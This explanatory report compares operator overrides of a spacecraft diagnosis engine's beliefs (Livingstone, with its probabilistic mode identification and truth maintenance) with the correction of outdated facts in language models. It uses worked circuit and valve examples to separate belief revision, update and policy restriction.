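# Correcting what a system believes: operator overrides in model-based diagnosis and fact editing in neural networks

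## Background: how a diagnosis engine and a language model each hold a fact

Model-based diagnosis is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out the condition of each part of a machine from a description of how the parts behave. A language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece, using numerical settings learned from a very large body of writing. Both systems hold facts about the world, and when one is wrong, somebody has to correct it.

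Take a spacecraft whose diagnosis software lists a data recorder as failed when the recorder works perfectly well. The onboard planner works from that list, so it leaves the recorder out of its plans and science data goes unrecorded. The case is invented, but such software can certainly be wrong in flight. In May 1999 a sensor value went missing aboard NASA's probe Deep Space 1 before it reached the diagnosis software, and Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, report that the software's estimate of the ion engine's state then parted from the engine's true state. (The discrepancy did no harm.)

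A language model can give an outdated answer about who holds a job. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, one model named Thomas Tuchel, who had left years before, instead of Luis Enrique. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), the source of this example, calls the error stale recall, meaning that the model returns a name that used to be correct. It distinguishes this from confabulation, where the person named never held the post. Commercial assistants make similar mistakes. RTHK's *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis as pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him, though assistants may also draw on web pages, so the fault may not lie in the model alone.

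An operator on the ground can correct the entry for the recorder by sending one short message with the device's name and new status. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* (Pell, Sawyer and colleagues) explains that once the Deep Space 1 software had declared a device failed, only such a message could bring it back into use, even if engineers had since got the device working again. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) records that NASA made this kind of correction a formal objective of the flight test.

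The language model has no entry for the coach that anyone could change. A user can put the right name into the question or tell the assistant to look it up. A writer for the National Catholic Register told ChatGPT to search the web after it denied that Pope Leo XIV existed, and it then corrected its answer. Either correction applies only to that conversation. The developer can train the model again on newer text, which is slow and expensive, or try an editing method such as ROME or MEMIT, which rewrites part of a trained network to change a single fact. An operator can correct the diagnosis engine with a message, while changing the language model takes a research method, because the two systems hold facts differently.

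### The diagnosis engine: components, modes and observations

Researchers developed the general theory of model-based diagnosis in the 1980s, working largely on faulty electronic circuits, and NASA engineers adapted it to spacecraft in the mid-1990s. NASA has continued this work. *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* (Aaseng, Do and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype for Gateway, a planned spacecraft that must run with or without a crew.

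The diagnosis engine that flew on Deep Space 1 is called Livingstone. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes its design. Livingstone was part of a larger program, the Remote Agent, which also contained a planner and an "executive" that issued commands to carry out the plans. The flight test ran for 29 hours from 17 May 1999 and another six on 21 May, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

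Livingstone divides the spacecraft into components. A component is any part whose condition the software tracks, such as a switch, a valve or a sensor, and each one has a short list of modes, the conditions it can be in. Some modes are healthy and some are failures. Bernard and colleagues give the full list for Deep Space 1, from which these are examples:

| Component | Number in the model | Modes |
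|---|---|---|
| Switch | 12 | on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off, unknown |
| Switch sensor | 12 | nominal, stuck on, stuck off, unknown |
| Current sensor | 3 | nominal, unknown |
| Thruster valve | 8 | nominal, stuck closed, unknown |
| Ion propulsion system | 1 | standby, startup, steady-state thrusting, shutdown, beam out, controller hung, unknown |
| Power bus | 3 | nominal |

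The engineers deliberately made these lists less detailed than the hardware. A switch can stick because its driver has failed or because too much current has welded it shut, but if the symptoms and the remedy are the same, one mode covers both. The "unknown" mode is compatible with any behaviour, so it covers whatever the engineers did not foresee. The power bus has no failure mode because the engineers thought its failure too unlikely, and too fatal, to be worth diagnosing. Livingstone can represent only the modes on these lists, so it cannot represent a broken power bus.

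The software usually cannot observe a mode directly, so it relies on commands and observations. Livingstone receives the commands as the executive sends them out. The observations are sensor readings that small programs called monitors have converted into rough categories. A reading of 0.3 amps, for instance, becomes "current is non-zero". Sensors are also components with their own failure modes, so an odd reading may point to a broken device or a broken sensor. In JPL's account, Marc Rayman, the mission's chief engineer, compared this to a car's warning light, which can come on because of a fault in the engine or in the light's own sensor.

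What ties modes to evidence is the system model, a description of how each component behaves in each of its modes. The description consists of constraints. For a closed valve, in the example that Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, use, the constraint is simply inflow = outflow = 0. Williams and Nayak write out a slightly richer case, the valve driver, a device that relays commands to a valve. Call the command that reaches the driver *cmd-in* and the command it passes on *cmd-out*. Then:

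- if mode = on, and cmd-in = open, then cmd-out = open;
- if mode = on, and cmd-in = close, then cmd-out = close;
- if mode = on, and cmd-in is anything else, then cmd-out = none;
- if mode = off, then cmd-out = none.

The driver has two more modes, resettable and failed, and a second group of rules describes how it moves between modes. For example, an "off" command switches a working driver to the off mode, while a driver in the failed mode stays there. A component can also enter a failure mode without any command.

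Engineers model the whole craft by connecting the component models much as they would wire the parts. The driver's cmd-out is the valve's incoming command, so the valve can open on command only while its driver is on. This follows from the connection, so engineers don't have to state it as a separate fact about the valve. Much of what makes an explicit diagnosis easy to correct depends on connections like this.

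In a simple case, the executive commands a switch off, but the monitor reports a non-zero current. The model implies that no current flows when the switch is off, so the command and the observation contradict a list that marks every part healthy. Some entry on the list has to change. The switch may be stuck on, or the current sensor may have failed, and Livingstone has to compute which explanation is more likely.

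The engine produces an explicit diagnosis that assigns one mode to every component. For Deep Space 1, this covered 57 components, the sum of the counts in Bernard and colleagues' list. Each entry is a named variable set to one of its possible modes, and people can read it. The Remote Agent sent its current diagnosis of the monitored devices to Earth, where a display called Stanley showed the spacecraft as a diagram and coloured each part by its condition, from green for on and working to red for permanent failure.

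### The language model: tokens, weights and activations

Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Work on changing single facts inside a trained network followed within a few years, including ROME and MEMIT in 2022.

The model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands. The prompt "The head coach of Paris Saint-Germain is" is roughly ten tokens. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

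Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For every token it computes how much to take from each earlier token, so that the vector at "is" can come to carry something about the club and something about the job. The second part is the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position by itself. In its plainest form it computes

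m = W_out · σ(W_in · h)

where h is the vector at that position, W_in and W_out are large tables of numbers, and σ is a fixed function that pushes negative values to zero or near it. The results do not replace the old vector. The layer adds them on, so that

h_new = h_old + a + m

with a for the contribution from attention and m for the contribution from the MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. If "Thomas" comes out well ahead of "Luis" after the prompt above, the user gets the outdated coach.

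The numbers in W_in, W_out and the corresponding tables for attention are the model's weights. A large model has billions of them, all set during training. A training program runs the network on a passage, compares the network's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that makes that token more probable. After many repetitions, training stops and the weights stay fixed. The vectors h, a and m are activations, which the network computes anew for each text and which are not kept after the conversation.

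This difference limits what an ordinary user can correct. Writing "Luis Enrique is now the coach" in the prompt changes the activations, which may well be enough to get the right answer. But it leaves the weights unchanged, so the next user, who doesn't include that hint, starts from the same weights as before.

No weight in a language model is labeled with a fact. The closest thing to labels is in the first lookup table, where each row belongs to a token, but a token is just a piece of text and doesn't specify a fact such as who coaches a club. Later layers have no labels, and the same W_out that contributes to a coach's name also contributes to capital cities, French verbs and the closing bracket in a line of code. An engineer can look up a switch's variable to see what Livingstone holds about it, but has to run a language model on a question to learn what it holds about a football club.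 Finding out which weights were responsible for the answer requires experimenting on the network while it runs.

### Fact triples and beliefs

Since the facts in the network have no labels, researchers write each one as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris) or (Paris Saint-Germain, head coach, Luis Enrique). The format comes from public databases such as Wikidata, which store facts in much the same way. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), for instance, takes its test cases from five Wikidata relations that have one holder at a time: head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach.

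In facts about who holds a job, the object changes while the subject and relation stay the same. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* handles this by treating the subject and relation as a question whose answer depends on the date. Each holder is the correct answer during their tenure, but the model's training text ends at some date, so an answer can match that text and still be wrong when someone asks. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that models that have only been pretrained mostly answer questions about the latest holder or host with a real but outdated one.

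One could also write a line of Livingstone's diagnosis as a triple, such as (camera switch, mode, stuck on). Those three parts correspond to things in the software: a component, its mode variable and the value stored in that variable. For a language model, the triple is an outside description of the answer a person wants from the network, and the weights may or may not contain anything with that structure.

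In this report, a "belief" is a state inside either system that represents how things are and influences what the system outputs or does. A paper tag on the data recorder that reads "failed" is not a belief, because it has no effect on the software. Neither is a loose wire that keeps the recorder from starting, because it represents nothing. Livingstone's entry for the recorder would qualify, because it represents the recorder's condition and the executive and planner act on it. A belief in this sense doesn't require consciousness or understanding, and it can be false.

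Researchers disagree about whether a language model meets the definition. Something in the weights plainly leads the model to answer "Thomas Tuchel", but it is harder to say whether it represents who runs the team or is only a tendency to produce that name after one kind of sentence. The model would behave differently in each case when the question changes, so experiments can help distinguish them.

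## How a diagnosis engine computes its beliefs, and why one change reaches the rest

Livingstone recomputes its list of modes when a new command or observation comes in. A correction to one entry is another input to that computation, so it can change entries that the operator never mentioned.

### What makes a list of modes a diagnosis

Johan de Kleer of Xerox and Brian Williams, who later co-designed Livingstone, worked out much of the theory. De Kleer and Williams, in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*, distinguish a candidate from a diagnosis. A candidate is any assignment of one mode to every component. A diagnosis is a candidate that does not contradict the evidence. For a machine that takes commands, an explicit diagnosis is therefore an assignment of modes for which

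model + commands + observations + assignment

contains no logical contradiction.

In the earlier example, a switch is commanded off but a sensor reports a current. "Switch off, sensor nominal" contradicts the report, so it isn't a diagnosis. "Switch stuck on, sensor nominal" and "switch off, sensor unknown" are both diagnoses. So is "switch stuck on, sensor unknown", which assumes that neither component is working normally.

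This test is weak because a diagnosis only has to be compatible with the readings, not predict them. A candidate that puts every component in the unknown mode almost always passes, since that mode fits any behaviour. Several diagnoses usually pass, so the engine has to rank them by probability.

### Five components and two readings

De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, work through a small arithmetic circuit with three multipliers and two adders:

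| Component | Operation when healthy | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3 × 2 | X = 6 |
| M2 | 2 × 3 | Y = 6 |
| M3 | 2 × 3 | Z = 6 |
| A1 | X + Y | F = 12 |
| A2 | Y + Z | G = 12 |

A technician measures F and gets 10, then measures G and gets the predicted 12. Each of the five components is either healthy or faulty, so there are 2⁵ = 32 candidates. The model doesn't specify how a faulty component behaves.

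The prediction F = 12 assumes that M1, M2 and A1 are all healthy. Since F is 10, at least one of them must be faulty. The three health assumptions, written {A1, M1, M2}, form a conflict, meaning a set of assumptions that cannot all hold.

G also yields a conflict, even though its measured value matches the prediction. If A1 and M1 are healthy, Y must be 10 − 6 = 4. If M3 and A2 are healthy as well, G must be 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is a conflict. The engine finds it by running the adder A1 backwards, from its output to one of its inputs. The constraint F = X + Y allows this, although no signal in the hardware travels that way.

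A diagnosis must include at least one faulty component from each conflict. A1 and M1 belong to both conflicts, so either is enough alone. M2 belongs only to {A1, M1, M2}, so it must be combined with A2 or M3 to cover the other conflict. The minimal candidates (those with no unnecessary components), written as lists of faulty components, are [A1], [M1], [A2, M2] and [M2, M3]. For [A2, M2], M2 might output 4, which lowers F to 10, while A2 adds 2 too many, which brings G back up to 12.

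Any larger set that contains a minimal candidate is also a diagnosis, so 27 of the 32 candidates remain. The two readings have ruled out only five, so the engine has to rely almost entirely on probability to tell the candidates apart.

Suppose each component fails independently with a probability of 1%. Before any reading, the candidate [A1] has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096, and [A2, M2] is 99 times less likely. Bayes's rule multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of getting the actual readings if that candidate were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. That chance is hard to estimate because a faulty adder could output anything. As a shortcut, De Kleer and Williams allow the engine to treat every surviving candidate as explaining the readings equally well. They found that this rarely changes how many measurements the engine needs.

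With the shortcut, the engine only has to add up the probabilities of the surviving candidates:

- A1 or M1 is faulty, or both are: 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199.
- A1 and M1 are healthy, M2 is faulty, and so is at least one of A2 and M3: 0.99² × 0.01 × 0.0199 = 0.000195.
- Total: 0.020095.

A1 and M1 are each faulty with probability 0.01 / 0.020095, or 49.8%, which includes cases where another component is faulty too. The probability that A1 is the only fault is 0.0096 / 0.020095, or 47.8%, which matches the 0.478 that de Kleer and Williams report. The probability that M2 is faulty is 0.01 × (0.0199 + 0.99² × 0.0199) / 0.020095, or 2.0%.

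Now an engineer tests A1 separately and declares it healthy. This rules out every candidate with a faulty A1. The remaining candidates with a faulty M1 have a total weight of 0.01. Those with a healthy M1, in which M2 and a partner are faulty, have a total weight of 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.0199 = 0.000197. The probability that M1 is faulty therefore rises to 0.01 / 0.010197, or 98.1%.

If the engineer then declares M1 healthy as well, the only diagnoses left are those with M2 and a partner. M2 is certainly faulty. A2 and M3 each stand at 0.01 / 0.0199, or 50.3%. (They add up to slightly more than 100% because both may be faulty.)

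| Probability of being faulty | After the two readings | A1 declared healthy | A1 and M1 declared healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 49.8% | 0% | 0% |
| M1 | 49.8% | 98.1% | 0% |
| M2 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 100% |
| A2 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 50.3% |
| M3 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 50.3% |

The conclusion about M2 follows from the conflict {A1, M1, M2}, which follows from the wiring and one reading. The engineer never mentioned M2, and the model has no rule to suspect M2 when A1 and M1 are healthy. Propagation is the change in other beliefs that ought to follow from a corrected one. The engine propagates corrections without special machinery because it never stored the five beliefs independently.

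A new measurement has the same kind of effect as a declaration. In the run de Kleer and Williams describe, the real fault is the unlikely pair [A2, M2]. After the readings of F and G, the engine computes which measurement will leave the least uncertainty on average. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the candidates, H = −Σ p log p, which is high when many candidates are about equally likely and low when one is much more likely than the rest. The engine chooses to measure X because the value there separates [A1] from [M1].

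The technician measures X and gets 6, as predicted. The probability of diagnosis [A1] jumps to 94.2%, but the diagnosis is wrong. Y then measures 4, so M2 must be faulty along with at least one other component. After Z measures 6, [A2, M2] is at 97.0% and A1 is back at its initial 1%. Even at 94%, the engine's belief about A1 was defeasible, meaning later evidence could overturn it.

### Livingstone: modes that change over time

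The circuit stays the same while the technician measures it, but a spacecraft changes as commands arrive, so Livingstone has to track its modes over time. Williams and Nayak assign a probability to each transition a component can make between modes, both the nominal transition, which it makes when it works properly, and the failure transitions.

Williams and Nayak call the computation of the current modes mode identification. Commands matter here because they determine which healthy mode to expect. In the simple version that the University of Washington's *Mode identification via Consistency-based diagnosis* teaches, a component is either in the healthy mode that its latest command called for or in one of its failure modes. Bayes's rule then ranks the possible transitions:

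p(transition | observations) ∝ p(observations | transition) × p(transition)

The factor p(observations | transition) is 0 if the transition contradicts the readings and 1 if it implies them. If it does neither, the factor has to be estimated, which Williams and Nayak say is difficult and needs more research.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the switch that received an "off" command sticks with a probability of 0.001 and that its current sensor fails with a probability of 0.003. If the sensor still reports a current, the sensor has probably failed (about 75%). Then a separate sensor on the device behind the switch reports that the device still has power. If the switch really is off, both sensors must have failed, and if they fail equally often, the probability of that is only 0.003², or 0.000009. The probability of "stuck on" therefore rises to about 99%, and the current sensor goes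 from probably faulty to almost certainly healthy, although no one has examined it.

On a whole spacecraft, the difficulty is the number of candidates. Williams and Nayak tested Livingstone on a simulated craft called Newmaap, a scaled-down version of the Saturn probe Cassini, with 80 components and an average of 3.5 modes each. That allows up to about 10⁴³ combinations. Livingstone avoids most of them with a method called conflict-directed best-first search:

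1. Take the most probable candidate that the engine has not yet checked.
2. Check it against the model and the observations.
3. If it passes, keep it, and stop once there are enough.
4. If it fails, find the conflict responsible, and add to the queue only new candidates that change at least one member of that conflict.

In the five-component circuit, the search starts with "everything healthy", which has a prior probability of 95.1%. This fails because of the conflict {A1, M1, M2}, so the engine skips the diagnoses in which only A2 or only M3 is faulty. It then tries [A1] and [M1], which pass, and [M2], which fails and reveals the conflict {A1, A2, M1, M3}. The engine has now found the two leading diagnoses among 32 candidates with four checks.

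The saving is much greater on Newmaap. Its model had 11,101 clauses, each a statement that at least one of several things is true. In seven failure scenarios, the engine checked 4 to 16 candidates and took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds on a mid-1990s workstation. It usually kept two leading explanations, because the craft had too few sensors for it to settle on one. On a standard set of digital circuits, the largest with 3,512 components, no diagnosis took more than two minutes. These results are good evidence that the search is fast, but weaker evidence of accuracy in flight, since the test designers had put in the faults.

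Hayden, Sweet and Shulman, in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*, describe propagation aboard a real satellite, again with simulated faults. NASA installed a rewritten engine, Livingstone 2, on Earth Observing One in 2004. One of the satellite's instruments has a cover that opens on command if it has power. In one scenario, the power supply failed and the cover didn't move. Livingstone 2 marked the supply as failed but left the cover marked as healthy, since a healthy cover doesn't move without power. The satellite's ordinary fault protection compares individual readings with fixed limits, so a power failure would set off many alarms at once, and an operator would have to work out the common cause.

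According to Tech Briefs, the engine on Deep Space 1 tracked only one hypothesis, whereas Livingstone 2 tracks several and can revise its past decisions when new observations arrive. In the circuit example, [A2, M2] could recover from a very low probability because the engine had never discarded it. An engine that keeps only its best explanation can't return to an alternative in this way.

### Recorded reasons

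To extract a conflict, an engine needs to know which assumptions led to the contradiction. It finds them through truth maintenance, a technique Jon Doyle developed at MIT in the 1970s. In *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, Doyle (1977) describes a program that attaches a justification to each fact, recording what the belief depends on. When a belief changes, the program re-examines every belief that depends on it. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) explains how a program can also follow the justifications back from a contradiction to the premises that produced it.

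The circuit engine keeps records of this kind. After the readings of F and G, they look like this:

| Derived value | Components that must be healthy for it to follow |
|---|---|
| X = 6 | M1 |
| X = 4 | A1 and M2; or A1, A2 and M3 |
| Y = 6 | M2; or A2 and M3 |
| Y = 4 | A1 and M1 |
| Z = 6 | M3; or A2 and M2 |
| Z = 8 | A1, A2 and M1 |

The table contains incompatible values because each one holds only under its own assumptions. The program uses its records of these assumptions to determine which values to withdraw and which to keep. Suppose it gives up the assumption that M2 is healthy. Y = 6 still has support, because G − Z is also 6 if A2 and M3 work. If the program also gives up the assumption that A2 is healthy, Y = 6 has no support left, and the program withdraws it together with X = 4. It keeps X = 6, which never depended on M2 or A2.

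Doyle's system also handled defaults. A reason had the form (I, O, c), meaning that the system believes c if it believes everything in list I and nothing in list O. A reason for "this valve is healthy" can have an empty I and an O that contains "there is evidence against this valve". The system then believes from the start that the valve is healthy, and drops that belief if it comes to believe there is evidence against the valve.

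Keeping records takes computing time, and engines limit this in different ways. The circuit engine works out in advance every minimal set of assumptions that supports each value. McAllester points out that this takes exponential time and memory in the worst case. A faster method applies one constraint at a time, in time proportional to the size of the constraint set when the constraints are clauses, but it misses some conclusions. For example, it never derives Q from "if P then Q" and "if not P then Q". Livingstone checks its candidates with this faster method. These omissions are tolerable for diagnosis, because an engine that misses a conflict may keep a candidate it should reject, but it won't reject one it should keep.

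Some philosophers and logicians think it is unnecessary to record the reasons for beliefs. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) contrasts two approaches to revising beliefs. In the foundations approach, a belief is kept only as long as there is a reason for it. In the coherence approach, a belief may be kept as long as it fits with the others, wherever it came from, and a revision should give up as few beliefs as possible.

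A program believes that it is raining, that a man called Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. It then has to give up the belief that it is raining. If the program records the reasons for its beliefs, it also drops the belief about the hat, provided that rain was the only reason for it. Consistency alone doesn't determine whether to drop that belief, because wearing a hat on a dry day contradicts nothing. If the aim is to keep as many beliefs as possible, the program keeps the belief about the hat.

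The logician Peter Gärdenfors, who defended the coherence approach, answered that a believer also ranks statements by how reluctantly it would give them up. When it stops believing that it is raining, it also stops believing that Oscar has his hat on if "it is raining or Oscar has no hat on" ranks above "it is raining or Oscar has his hat on". This works only because the ranking now contains the information that the hat depended on the rain. Gärdenfors also objected that tracking reasons takes too much effort for the little it brings, since people seldom withdraw a justification. Experiments also show that people often keep a belief after its evidence has been discredited.

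Doyle replies that a useful program need not imitate people, and that a ranking rich enough to replace the reasons would probably take at least as much work to keep up to date, though Doyle says that no precise analysis of that work exists. Doyle also concludes that the two approaches differ less than their defenders suppose, because truth maintenance systems are also designed to make minimal changes.

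That seems right as theory, but the difference matters in practice to someone who has to correct a program. A person can read "hat, because rain" and check it, but hardly anyone could predict from a ranking of either-or statements what will happen to the belief about the hat. A diagnosis engine borrows from both approaches. Consistency defines what counts as a diagnosis, and failure probabilities partly fill the role of Gärdenfors's ranking by determining which assumption to give up first. The recorded reasons narrow the choice to assumptions involved in the contradiction.

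### What the engineers have to supply

All of this depends on a model that people have written by hand, and anything missing from that model can lead the engine to false conclusions. Suppose that all five components in the circuit are fine, but the wire from M1 to A1 is damaged, so A1 receives 4 instead of 6. F is 10 and G is 12, as before. The model doesn't include wires. An engineer tests A1 and M1, finds both healthy and declares them so. The engine now concludes with certainty that M2 is faulty, and that A2 or M3 is faulty too. Both conclusions are false, even though the engineer's statements were correct and the engine used the same arithmetic as before.

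The unknown mode is a partial remedy. De Kleer and Williams illustrate it in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* with three inverters in a row, A, B and C, each of which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. An input of 0 should give an output of 1, but the output is 0. A and B usually fail by always outputting 1, and C by always outputting 0. After a second test, with an input of 1 and the correct output of 0, the engine gives 45% each to "B stuck at 1" and "C stuck at 0", and 5.6% to "A stuck at 0". It also gives each inverter a 1.4% chance of being in the unknown mode, which means it is faulty in some way that nobody has described.

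The second test made the unknown modes less likely, because the leading explanations predicted its result and the unknown modes predicted nothing. It didn't rule anything out. If readings contradicted all the described modes, only an unknown mode would remain, and the operator would learn only that a component was misbehaving, not how or what to do about it. An unknown mode also has to belong to a component on the list, so in the circuit with the damaged wire, the engine would assign it to a healthy adder or multiplier.

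The circuit engine also assumes that components fail independently and that faults do not come and go. De Kleer and Williams say that it could handle linked failures, but only with much more data on how components fail together.

Writing a model for a real spacecraft takes a lot of work. Hayden and colleagues could reuse the Livingstone 2 engine unchanged, but engineers have to rebuild the model and the software that monitors the readings for each new system. When Earth Observing One took on new activities, the team wanted to extend the model but lacked the resources to develop and test a larger one properly, so they made only minimal changes.

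The engine ran for at least 143 days in orbit and reported two faults that did not exist, both times reasoning correctly from incomplete or mistimed inputs. In one case, it received readings produced by certain radio commands but not the commands themselves. In the other, an overloaded processor delayed the notice of a command to switch on a motor's power, so in the log the power came on about 0.3 seconds before the command. No real fault within the engine's scope occurred in those 143 days, so its successes in orbit (16 of 17 planned scenarios) were all on simulated faults.

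In *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, Kurien and Moreno (2010) look back on various testbeds and flight experiments with this technology and report that its benefits for spacecraft operations fell short of what they expected.

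## What an operator does when overriding a diagnosis

Both faults that Livingstone 2 wrongly reported in orbit came from missing or late inputs. People on the ground can often catch such errors because they have information the engine lacks, such as the full command log or a test on duplicate hardware. Pell and colleagues provide for these corrections in a part of their operations design called "Fault Diagnosis Overrides". They describe the full design of the Remote Agent, but the 1999 experiment flew only a subset of it.

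### Two messages

The design gives operators two override messages. MI_HEALTH_UPDATE (MI stands for mode identification) is a belief override, which changes the diagnosis and so what the system holds to be true of a component. EXEC_POLICY_UPDATE is a policy override, which changes what the system may use or do without changing the diagnosis. It declares a device usable or unusable to the executive, whatever mode the diagnosis assigns to it.

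Pell and colleagues give the example of a data recorder that occasionally loses data in a way the engine's monitors don't detect. An operator who is convinced that the recorder is broken can use MI_HEALTH_UPDATE to enter it as failed. An operator who only wants to avoid using it until engineers have investigated can use EXEC_POLICY_UPDATE to declare it unusable. The diagnosis then still lists the recorder as healthy, but the executive doesn't use it.

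Either way, the spacecraft stops storing data on the recorder. The difference matters if the recorder later stops answering status requests. If the engine already lists the recorder as failed, that explains the silence. If the engine lists it as healthy and the executive just isn't using it, the silence is a new symptom, and the engine has to look for a cause.

Operators could also command the hardware directly. Bernard and colleagues explain that the Remote Agent accepted low-level commands from the ground. But switching on a recorder this way doesn't correct the entry that stops the planner from using it.

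### How a change takes effect

If an operator declares a failed device healthy, the software in Pell and colleagues' design tries the device and diagnoses the failure again. The executive sends the device a command, and the readings contradict the operator's entry. The software may first try several times to recover the device. In the scenarios for Deep Space 1, it retried a camera switch repeatedly before classing it as permanently stuck. The operator's mistake wastes some time and some commands, but nobody has to retract it.

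If an operator declares a device failed while the spacecraft is using it, the normal recovery starts. Bernard and colleagues describe this recovery process. When a task needs a switch to be on, the executive "locks" that property, which means it tries to keep the switch on until the task ends. It also keeps a database of the states that Livingstone infers. If the switch's entry changes, the executive checks the change against its locks, interrupts the tasks that depend on the switch and tries to turn it back on. It may resend the command or request a recovery action from Livingstone. If nothing works in time, it puts the spacecraft into a safe waiting state and requests a new plan from the planner that doesn't rely on the switch. Because the executive responds to the changed entry, an operator's message can start this sequence just as a sensor reading can.

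A device that an operator returns to service may sit unused until the next plan. The planner bases each plan on a description of the spacecraft that the executive supplies at the start, including the expected health of its devices. If the recorder was listed as failed at that point, the plan has no tasks for it. If the operator corrects the entry on Monday and the plan runs until Thursday, the recorder may sit idle for three days despite the corrected diagnosis.

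The operator can avoid the wait by forcing a replan, but the plans for the Deep Space 1 experiment took 50 to 90 minutes to generate. When the software replans after a failure, it discards the rest of the old plan and stays in standby until the new one is ready. A forced replan would presumably do the same, so for a spare recorder it may be better to wait.

### Correcting, reporting and restricting

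An operator may send a message about a valve because the diagnosis engine got its state wrong, because engineers have since repaired it, or because the mission team wants to spare it. In each case the operator changes one setting for one valve, but the three changes should have different effects on everything else.

Suppose the executive commands a valve to open and a flow sensor reports no flow. In this example, the valve sticks with a probability of 0.003 and the sensor fails with a probability of 0.001; both numbers are invented. The shortcut from the circuit example gives a 75% probability that the valve is stuck and a 25% probability that the sensor has failed. The engine's leading diagnosis is therefore that the valve is stuck closed and the sensor is working.

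Engineers then notice that the thruster behind the valve has been turning the spacecraft exactly as commanded, so the valve must have been open all along. The operator is only correcting a mistaken belief about the valve, whose state has not changed. If the valve was open, the report of no flow was false, so the probability that the sensor has failed should rise from 25% to 100%.

Logicians call this kind of correction revision. Its standard theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) summarizes the theory's three operations. Expansion adds a statement to a body of beliefs, and contraction removes one. Revision adds a statement that contradicts the existing beliefs, then adjusts them until they are consistent again. As in the coherence approach, the adjustment should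 give up as little as possible, starting with the least important beliefs. Here, the system has to give up the belief that the sensor works, but there is no reason to give up any beliefs about the camera or the fuel tank.

AGM describes what a good revision looks like but not how a program should find one. Shapiro finds it "most amazing" that the AGM literature and the literature on truth maintenance almost never cite each other, since they deal with the same problem. A truth maintenance system can trace a contradiction to a set of suspect assumptions, but it is much less clear how it should pick the one to drop. A system called SNeBR shows the user the suspects and lets them choose. An operator who corrects a misread valve makes much the same choice, but with evidence that the engine never received.

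The case of the repaired valve is different because the world itself has changed. Shapiro lists a changed world and conflicting sources as separate reasons for changing a body of beliefs. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in 1991 that the two reasons also call for separate operations. They used "revision" for taking in new information about a world that has stayed the same, and "update" for adjusting beliefs to a world that has changed. In a revision, the system keeps the possibilities that agree with the new statement, if there are any. In an update, it takes every situation it considers possible, changes each one just enough to make the new statement true, and keeps all the results.

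Suppose the ground team warms the valve, which frees it if it was stuck and does nothing if it wasn't. The valve now works. There were two main possibilities before the repair:

- The valve was stuck and the sensor was working. The repair turns this into a working valve and a working sensor.
- The valve was working and the sensor had failed. The repair changes nothing, so the sensor is still broken.

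The probability that the sensor has failed stays at 25%, because warming a valve provides no evidence about the sensor. If the engine treated the message as a revision, it would conclude with certainty that the sensor was broken, and it would probably be wrong.

The engineers might also know that the valve had been stuck, perhaps because they watched the thruster fail to fire. In that case the sensor's report of no flow was correct, so the probability that the sensor has failed drops to 0.1%, its rate before any of this happened. The operator has then told the system both that the valve was stuck earlier and that it has since been repaired. The valve's entry is "healthy" in all three cases, but the sensor is certainly broken in one, possibly broken in another and almost certainly fine in the third.

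The last valve works, but its seal is wearing out and the mission needs the valve for a maneuver next year. The operator wants the spacecraft to use another valve until then. The system's beliefs about this valve's mode are correct and up to date, so a policy override is the right message.

An operator could get a similar effect by entering the valve as stuck closed, but the engine would then be reasoning from a false belief. In the model, nothing flows through a valve that is stuck closed. If a sensor later reported some flow, the engine might resolve the contradiction by diagnosing a fault in a healthy sensor. It might instead infer that the valve isn't stuck, and the executive would then be free to use the valve that the operator was trying to save.

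| What the operator knows | Kind of act | Message | Valve's entry afterwards | Probability that the sensor has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The valve was never stuck | revision | MI_HEALTH_UPDATE | healthy | 100% |
| The valve works now, whatever its earlier state | update | MI_HEALTH_UPDATE | healthy | 25% |
| The valve was stuck and works now | revision, then update | MI_HEALTH_UPDATE | healthy | 0.1% |
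| The valve works but the mission needs it later | policy | EXEC_POLICY_UPDATE | unchanged | unchanged |

The probabilities in the table are what an ideal reasoner would conclude. Pell and colleagues' design uses the same message for revision and update, and a device's name and new status aren't enough to determine which one the operator means. This could matter a good deal on an engine like the one on Deep Space 1, which tracked a single hypothesis. If its list has a stuck valve and a working sensor before the message, the message changes the valve to healthy and leaves the sensor as working, which is the right result if the valve was stuck and has been freed.

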